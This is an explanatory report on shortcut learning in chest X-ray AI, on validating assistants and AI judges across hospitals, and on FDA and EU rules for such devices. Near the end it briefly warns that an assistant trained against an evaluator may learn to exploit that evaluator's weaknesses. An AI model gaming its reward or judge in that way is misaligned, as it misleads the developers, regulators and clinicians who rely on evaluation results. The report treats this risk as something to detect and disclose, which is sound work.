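CheXagent missed 8% to 44% of positive cases in MIMIC-CXR, depending on the finding. In PadChest it missed every positive case for five of the six findings and 89% for the sixth. When asked for a statement on each finding, MedGemma reported none as present in 21,862 judgements on PadChest. Each finding was present in at most 9.3% of the PadChest cases, so MedGemma's accuracy was above 90% for all six. A hospital that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked well.

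These failures don't prove that the models relied on a Boston shortcut, because the archives also differ in their patients and in how software extracted the labels. The question format affected the results too. LLaVA-Med's answers marked every finding as absent in one format and as present in the other. CheXagent's probabilities for "yes" and "no" separated positive from negative PadChest cases with an AUC of 0.692, so the images did contain usable information. Yu, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether MedGemma's silence came from the model, the prompt or the software that interpreted its answers.

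They also tested whether a hospital could estimate the reliability of each type of answer, such as "effusion present", from 25 to 200 local labels. One of the best methods starts from an average rate and updates it with local counts. If *y* of *n* local answers of that type agree with the label, the estimate is

(y + α) / (n + α + β),

where α and β represent what earlier data suggest. The mean squared error was 0.085, compared with 0.118 when every answer got the same overall rate. A more elaborate procedure, which chose among seven methods according to how they had done at the other hospitals, scored 0.108. Simple local counting was therefore more useful than experience from elsewhere. Even so, the method's 95% intervals contained the observed result only 87.0% of the time, and 78.2% of the time in MIMIC-CXR.

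### Estimating the fall without outside data

A developer may have no second hospital to test in. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate external performance from the original data:

1. Train a model in the usual way and measure its AUC on held-out patients.
2. Randomly rearrange the pixels within each image. This destroys the anatomy but keeps the same mix of light and dark pixels.
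3. Train a second model of the same design on the shuffled images, and measure its AUC on shuffled images from held-out patients. Any result above 0.5 must come from the mix of pixel values, which often depends on the scanner and its settings.
4. Calculate: estimated external AUC = normal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

The team tried this on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. The data included X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries, for which they shuffled the words and letters. These are some of the results:

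| Task | Normal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest findings, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Five chest findings, CheXpert to NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Interstitial lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Two heart conditions on tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

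The "external" scans in the lung-disease test were taken to plan radiotherapy, on another department's scanners in the same hospital network. Even within one network, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.66 on these scans.

Ong Ly and colleagues report that internal testing overestimated external AUC by 0.20 on average, while their method underestimated it by 0.04. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that second average, and the method's typical error across the 11 pairs of datasets was about 0.05 in either direction. Guessing the average external AUC, 0.68, for every pair would have given an error of 0.06, although nobody could have known that average in advance. Much of the method's advantage over internal testing therefore comes from predicting a large drop in AUC.

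The estimate can fail, as it did for the heart tracings. The model trained on shuffled tracings still had an AUC of 0.60 on shuffled tracings from outside, so the method had subtracted some signal that did carry over. The method can also miss shortcuts, because moving the pixels destroys the shape of a side marker, and a thin chest tube may barely change the mix of brightness. The team suggests other ways of hiding the medical signal, such as covering the lungs before training a pneumonia model. In every version the developer has to train a second model, so a hospital can't use the method on an assistant it has bought.

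Pooling two hospitals' data did not solve the problem. A model trained on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had an AUC of 0.77 on NIH images, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on either one alone. Adding NIH images to the MIMIC-CXR training data lowered the AUC on CheXpert from 0.73 to 0.69. The networks trained on pooled data may have learned to recognize each source and apply a separate shortcut to it, as Zech's network could have done.

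### How a shortcut can survive external validation

Testing at a second hospital can expose a shortcut only if the suspected cue relates differently to the disease there. Even a distant hospital may not differ in this way, because hospitals share many practices. The earlier model that only detects chest tubes would keep its Youden index of 0.70 at any hospital where 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of the others had a tube, whatever the make of scanner. In an emergency department where only 20% of pneumothorax patients and 5% of the others had a tube yet, the index would fall to 0.15.

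The external test data may also have been part of the model's training data. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reports that 11 of 14 models had trained only on chest X-rays, mainly from MIMIC-CXR. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) audited 13 studies, 8 of which used MIMIC-CXR for testing. A buyer seldom knows everything a commercial model was trained on, so recent unpublished images from the buyer's own hospital are a safer test. A summary of the review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng advises caution when external performance is higher than internal performance, because the data may have leaked or may not represent real patients.

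If the same software extracts labels from both hospitals' reports, it can make the same mistakes in each set, and a model that has learned those mistakes will score well at both hospitals. A researcher with medical imaging training reread 150 of the studies used by Yu, Wang and colleagues and agreed only moderately with the archive labels (kappa 0.50). The team had deliberately included suspected errors in this sample, so agreement across the whole archives is probably higher.

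### Fairness corrections that did not transfer

A correction for a shortcut may work at one hospital but not at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, researchers trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, many with methods meant to reduce differences in error rates between patient groups. Several of these methods reduced the differences on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUC. The researchers then tested the classifiers on five other collections.

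Models that did better overall at their home hospital also tended to do better at other hospitals, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness at home and elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer at home tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient trait, and positive but weak in three more.

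A gap between groups can also appear at a new hospital when the original results gave no sign of it. One model trained on CheXpert wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate there, but on MIMIC-CXR the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

The study then compared ways to choose a model using only the original data. Choosing the model whose embeddings contained the least information about the patient trait led to smaller gaps on other datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. This is a reasonable rule for choosing between otherwise similar models, but it doesn't replace a local test. The study also set a new decision threshold for each dataset, which a hospital can do only if it has local labels. The gaps might have been different with the original threshold.

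### The evaluator also has to move

A hospital might avoid the cost of specialists by having the developer's checker grade the assistant's answers. Suppose the checker has the same acceptance rates as in the earlier training example, 90% for right answers and 71% for wrong ones. If the assistant's true accuracy is 60% at the first hospital and 50% at the second, the pass rates are

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.71 × 0.40 = 82.4%

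0.90 × 0.50 + 0.71 × 0.50 = 80.5%.

A ten-point fall in accuracy appears as a fall of 1.9 points. Each hospital would need about 6,600 checked answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, or about 390 if specialists graded the answers without error.

When the checker's error rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the pass-rate equation for accuracy:

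true accuracy = (pass rate − false-acceptance rate) / (sensitivity − false-acceptance rate).

For the second hospital, this gives (0.805 − 0.71) / (0.90 − 0.71) = 50%, which is correct. But the correction works only if the checker makes errors at the same rates at both hospitals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to GPT-5.4's comparisons of peer-review comments, lists this assumption as a limitation. There is good reason to doubt it at a new hospital, because the scans, wording and mix of mistakes may all change.

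Suppose true accuracy at the second hospital is still 50% and the checker still accepts 90% of right answers, but its false-acceptance rate has changed:

| Wrong answers accepted at the second hospital | Pass rate | "Corrected" accuracy using the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77.5% | 34% |
| 71% (unchanged) | 80.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 74% |

In the last row, the assistant has become worse, but both the pass rate and the corrected accuracy have risen. A one-point change in the false-acceptance rate changes the corrected accuracy by 2.6 points, because the formula divides by the checker's Youden index, which is only 0.19 here. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small.

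Measuring the rates again locally removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If specialists grade 400 random answers and find half of them right, and the checker grades another 1,000, the corrected accuracy has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The specialists' 400 grades alone would give a margin of about 5 points, so with a checker this weak, the hospital should use those grades instead.

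A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, combines the two sources more safely:

estimated accuracy = specialists' average + λ × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate on the specialists' sample).

The factor λ depends on how well the checker predicts the specialists' grades. If the checker predicts them poorly, λ is close to zero and the estimate is little more than the specialists' average. The specialists have to grade answers from the assistant under test, so the hospital can't reuse grades of an older version's answers.

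### Evaluators at a second hospital

Few tests have measured how well checkers work at other hospitals. One encouraging example is *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, published in October 2026, which tested how well the language model Qwen3 detected errors in 44,839 reports from a second centre. Its balanced accuracy was 0.94, but its F1 score on reports containing errors was 0.97 for the chest and 0.84 for the spine, so the overall result does not apply equally to every department. The study tested only whether the model could find errors in a report's text, which doesn't show how well a checker would judge an image.

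Sun, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, found that an evaluator, the CheXpert labelling software, failed in a new setting. They trained a report-writing model on reports from Indiana and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. Measures to make its reports less repetitive appeared to raise the F1 score for clinical labels from 0.074 to 0.169. But CheXpert had marked 393 of the 401 new reports as describing an enlarged heart, and the researchers traced these labels mainly to a recurring phrase that described a normal heart size.

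Many of the Boston patients did have an enlarged heart according to their reference reports, so the misreading raised the model's score. With that finding excluded, the new version scored 0.061 lower than the old one instead of 0.094 higher. A developer who relied on the original score would have chosen the version that did worse on the other 13 labels.

Sun and colleagues also found that 381 of the 575 reports MedGemma generated for the Indiana X-rays were word-for-word copies of another report in the set. Some repetition is reasonable for normal X-rays, but a hospital can easily count identical reports and should look at the patients they describe.

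### A protocol for a new hospital

1. **Fix the system.** Record the versions of the assistant and evaluator, the prompts, the question format, the image processing and any thresholds. A result applies only to that combination.

2. **Draw a local sample.** Take consecutive recent patients from every department and scanner that will use the assistant. Add a separate set of cases that break suspected links, such as a tube without a pneumothorax and a pneumothorax without a tube. Don't mix this set into the overall accuracy, because it doesn't reflect the usual patients.

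3. **Use specialist readers.** Two specialists in the type of scan should label the images without seeing the original report or the assistant's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. Use a more accurate test, such as CT for a chest X-ray finding, where patients have had one.

4. **Audit the evaluator on the same patients.** Have specialists grade a random sample of the assistant's answers, then calculate the shares of right and wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Report these rates for each finding where the numbers allow.

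5. **Count the patients in each subgroup.** Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found that only 77 of 545 studies of commercial products gave both the size of a subgroup and its results. An overall figure can hide a great deal. The lowest sensitivity a subgroup could have is

   1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of the patients with the disease.

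If overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of the patients with the disease, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of those patients, it could be zero. Walston and colleagues calculate that measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points requires about 139 patients with the disease in each subgroup. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 1,400 patients per subgroup.

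6. **Give confidence intervals.** Resample whole patients, since several answers about one patient are not independent. If the result includes a correction for the evaluator's errors, resample its error rates too, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did. Decide before the test how poor a result would rule out using the assistant, and compare that limit with the unfavourable end of the interval.

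7. **Repeat after every update.** A new assistant, evaluator, prompt or scanner can change the error rates. Keep the old images and answers, and have the new evaluator grade the old answers first. The assistant's answers are the same, so any change in the score comes from the evaluator. Then test the new assistant on both the old images and a fresh local sample, because developers may have tuned it to the old ones.

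## What regulators ask for

After testing an assistant at several hospitals, a developer may have to show the results to a regulator. US and EU rules mainly concern how well a product works, for which patients, and how the developer will monitor and update it. None of the expectations below is specifically a test for shortcuts, although a European duty to look for bias comes close.

Several of these rules are unfinished or postponed:

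| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Final, January 2026 |
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final, latest version August 2025 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft from January 2025, final version planned |
| EU amendments to the AI Act | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
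| Revision of the EU's medical device regulations | Proposal, with a vote in Parliament due in December |

### Why image-reading software is a device in the United States

American law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers this exemption. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), software must meet four criteria to qualify. The first excludes anything intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image", so an assistant that reads chest X-rays remains a device even if a doctor checks every answer.

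Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance changed. Covington sees no fundamental deregulation, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software a day after issuing the new guidance. The disagreement matters little for image readers. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute said he expected little effect on traditional radiology AI. Any opening is more likely to be for language models that work from text.

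The first criterion concerns what the software is meant to analyse, which may differ from what its answers depend on. On one set of chest X-ray cases, GPT-5 scored no better with the text and image than with the text alone. A product that gave GPT-5 both the text and the image would be a device. A version that gave it only the text would pass the first criterion and could be exempt if it met the other three, even though the two versions might give nearly the same answers.

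The same distinction applies to evaluators. A checker sold to hospitals to compare draft reports with X-rays would fail the first criterion, while one that compared two reports would not. For a judge that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, the question is instead whether its verdicts are good evidence about the assistant.

### What the FDA expects developers to show

The FDA's most relevant text on evidence is its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document that covers a product's whole life, including its data, its user interface and risks that appear after release. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of guidance it plans to issue, so the 2025 text appears to still be a draft. Final guidance would not be binding either, since the law firm Knobbe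 Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's architecture, validate its performance and safety across representative populations, address bias early, and monitor the product for changes in performance over time (drift).

A model could do well on representative populations and still rely on a shortcut. The invented pneumothorax model, for example, finds 94% of cases with a chest tube and 50% of those without. If three-quarters of the pneumothorax patients in every group have a tube, its sensitivity will be 83% for men and women, in each age group and at each hospital. The developer could report all of these figures accurately without revealing that the model misses half of the untreated patients. Reporting sensitivity separately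 for patients with and without a tube would reveal it.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. If fewer patients have tubes when the X-ray is taken, the model's sensitivity will fall, but the hospital will notice only if it has a reliable reference. A checker that relies on tubes would approve many of the missed cases, because it also reads an X-ray without a tube as normal. Radiologists' reports are a better reference, as long as the radiologists did not see the model's answer first.

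### Planning for a new reward model or judge

Developers often want to retrain an assistant after its release. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that a developer submits before making such changes. Knobbe Martens explains that a plan describes the modifications the developer intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA has reviewed the plan, the developer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing submission, Fox reports in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*. The first final version of the guidance, from December 2024, added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals.

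This general description suggests where reward models and judges belong, although it is not an FDA ruling on either. Retraining with a new reward model changes what the assistant learns, so it belongs among the planned modifications. A judge or checker that decides whether an update is good enough belongs in the assessment.

Replacing the evaluator can change the outcome even if the written pass mark stays the same. Suppose a plan allows an update only if the checker accepts at least 80% of the assistant's answers, and the assistant is right 70% of the time. Both checkers below accept 90% of right answers:

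| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate | Update allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0.90 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 69.0% | No |
| Replacement | 71% | 0.90 × 70% + 0.71 × 30% = 84.3% | Yes |

A careful change control plan would name the evaluator's version and prompt, set limits on its error rates, and treat replacing the evaluator as a change to the assessment. It should also state in advance what result would stop an update, as Vosoughi and colleagues did in their checklist experiment. Their rule would suit such a plan well because it required an improvement and limited any rise in false alarms.

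### The European delay

In the EU, both the medical device regulation and the AI Act apply to AI medical devices. The AI Act classes the AI in a device as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and an outside body must assess the device. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the political agreement on amending the Act keeps this classification for AI-enabled devices.

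The European Union adopted the amendments in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They postpone the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies (the organisations that assess devices), describes the extension as only one year.

The July regulation also settled, for now, how the two laws fit together. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws it lists in Section A, but most of them apply to products under Section B laws only once the EU has written them into those laws. The European Parliament wanted to put the AI duties for medical devices into device law, while the Council, which represents national governments, preferred parallel requirements. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the Council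 prevailed. The device regulations stayed in Section A, and only machinery moved to Section B.

A single assessment can cover the parallel requirements. Team-NB points to MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance from the EU's device and AI bodies, whose Question 27 describes an integrated procedure. Under certain conditions, notified bodies approved under device law may also assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. However, that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, and Team-NB warns that its members may need a completely new designation under the AI Act.

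### Another revision on the way

The present arrangement may not last. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* summarises the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulations. One clause would move the regulations to Section B. Parliament is due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal before it becomes law.

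Team-NB argues that developers would have the same duties under either list, because a move to Section B would transfer the AI duties into the device regulations. The German Medical Association (2026) is less confident and wants the EU either to drop the move or to write the high-risk requirements explicitly into device law. The association has a good point, because moving an entry between lists doesn't by itself create duties in another law. When the EU moved machinery, it required the Commission to add the corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028 to avoid a legal gap.

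The duties could also shrink without a move. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act requirements can be limited. Its guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due by 1 August 2027. A developer planning a study now can't know exactly which documents it will need in 2028. Waiting would still be a mistake, because it takes time to recruit patients and collect specialist labels and well-matched image pairs, all of which will be useful under either arrangement.

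### Bias and the data needed to find it

Of these texts, the AI Act comes closest to requiring shortcut testing, through its duty to detect, prevent and correct bias. The duty covers biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, or that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Union's July regulation also lists unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness or accuracy among the risks the AI Act addresses.

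This could reasonably be read as covering chest tubes, because a model that finds treated pneumothoraces and misses untreated ones makes systematic errors that endanger a recognisable group of patients. But a developer could answer that bias means treating people with different personal characteristics unequally, and that having a chest tube is not a personal characteristic. The July regulation's example of bias, in tools that score applications for public permits or licences, is closer to that narrower meaning. Unless a standard or guideline says which reading is right, a developer could comply with its own reading of the duty by testing for differences by age, sex and race but not by whether patients have a chest tube.

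Testing for race has its own difficulty, because the tester needs to know each patient's race. The July regulation lets developers of high-risk AI use specially protected personal data to find and correct bias, but only if strictly necessary. Hospitals that use the systems may do so too, without being obliged to. Three of the conditions affect how a tester would work:

- **Other data must be insufficient.** If synthetic or anonymised data would do the job, the exception does not apply. Vohra changed the stated age, sex and race in prompts about patients who did not exist, so that kind of test would not justify using real records. A comparison of error rates on real X-rays might.
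- **No other party may have access.** A developer would find it hard to meet this condition while sending the protected data to another company's judge. Running the judge on its own computers would be safer.
- **The data must be deleted.** The developer has to delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This conflicts with keeping a fixed test set to repeat after every update, so the developer should decide at the start which records it can lawfully keep and how it will test later versions.

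The July regulation also extends the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards and other laws. This could help with the shortage of prospective testing, which Sivakumar and colleagues found among American radiology devices.

### Changes and monitoring after release

A developer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change. A significant design change after that date triggers all the new duties, including a new conformity assessment.

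The grace period gives developers an incentive to leave a known shortcut unfixed. If a developer discovers in 2029 that its assistant relies on chest tubes, retraining the assistant could count as a significant change and trigger the AI Act's duties, while leaving the shortcut in place would not. The medical device regulation applies in either case.

The explanation of the grace period does not define "significant" or mention reward models. The following readings are therefore inferences from the general wording:

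| Change | What happens to the product | US change control plan | EU grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model used for retraining | The assistant's weights change | List it among the modifications | May be a significant design change |
| New judge used only for testing | The assistant stays the same | Revise the method of assessment | Probably not a design change |
| New built-in checker that blocks some answers | Doctors see different answers | List it among the modifications | May be a significant design change |

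A built-in checker may itself count as a safety component under the amended AI Act, which defines the term to include any part of an AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health. A checker that withholds unsupported findings from doctors appears to fit that definition. One that only improves the style of a report probably does not, unless its failure could endanger patients.

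The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The July regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Developers will therefore have considerable freedom in what they monitor. A checker's average pass rate can hide a fall in accuracy, so the plan should have specialists regularly grade a sample of answers.

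### Whether a judge's verdict can count as evidence

The FDA and EU expectations above don't cover the use of AI judges as evidence, so they neither permit nor prohibit it. The safest course is for developers to treat the judge as a measuring instrument and report its errors along with its measurements.

Those errors can be large enough to change a regulator's decision. The weak checker in the two-hospital example passed 82.4% of the answers when only 60% were right. If a submission contained only the pass rate, a reviewer could not detect the difference.

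The main result should therefore come from specialists' grades. A developer that also submits an AI evaluator's verdicts should report the evaluator's version, prompt and inputs. It should also report how often the evaluator accepted answers that specialists graded as right, and how often it accepted those they graded as wrong. If the evaluator chooses between two answers, the developer should show that the choice reverses when the image is replaced with one that makes the other answer correct. The developer should also disclose whether the same evaluator supplied the training reward, because the assistant may have learned to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses.

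### Products that have reached the FDA

The FDA has begun to clear products built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In September 2026, it cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, reportedly one of the first chest X-ray products of its kind to be cleared (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026). The software detects and locates suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), which is a narrower job than drafting a report. It looks for pneumothorax, among other findings, so a hospital considering it should ask for its sensitivity in patients with and without a chest tube.

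Report-drafting software is at an earlier stage. The FDA has granted breakthrough device designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text from chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The tool is still in development and would cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own report-drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

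A breakthrough designation does not authorise a company to sell its product, and the FDA does not appear to have authorised any software that drafts full radiology reports from images. Hospitals therefore have no authorised product that shows what evidence the FDA considers sufficient, or whether it asks about shortcuts or AI judges.

### Tests that fit the expectations

Developers can still use the general expectations to organise their evidence. The tests below are suggestions, and no regulator has endorsed them as sufficient.

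| Expectation | Source | Test that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance across representative populations | FDA draft | Recent patients from several hospitals, labelled by specialists, with results by age, sex, race and suspected cue |
| Detection and correction of bias | FDA draft; AI Act from August 2028 | Comparison of patients with and without a chest tube; prompts that differ only in the patient's stated race |
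| Accuracy | AI Act from August 2028 | Balanced accuracy for each finding, reported beside a text-only control |
| Robustness | AI Act from August 2028 | Same-label and opposite-label image swaps; reliable and misleading versions of the same clinical note |
| Predictable behaviour | AI Act from August 2028 | Repeated and reworded questions, and cases with the image missing |
| Assessment of planned changes | FDA guidance on change control plans | The old and new assistants tested on the same cases and on a fresh sample, with a pass mark and evaluator fixed in advance |
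| Monitoring after release | FDA draft; AI Act from August 2028 | Specialists' grades for a regular random sample, with the evaluator's error rates measured again each time |
| Safety of a built-in checker | AI Act from August 2028, if the checker is a safety component | False acceptances among the assistant's real mistakes, including re-expanded lungs with the tube still in place |
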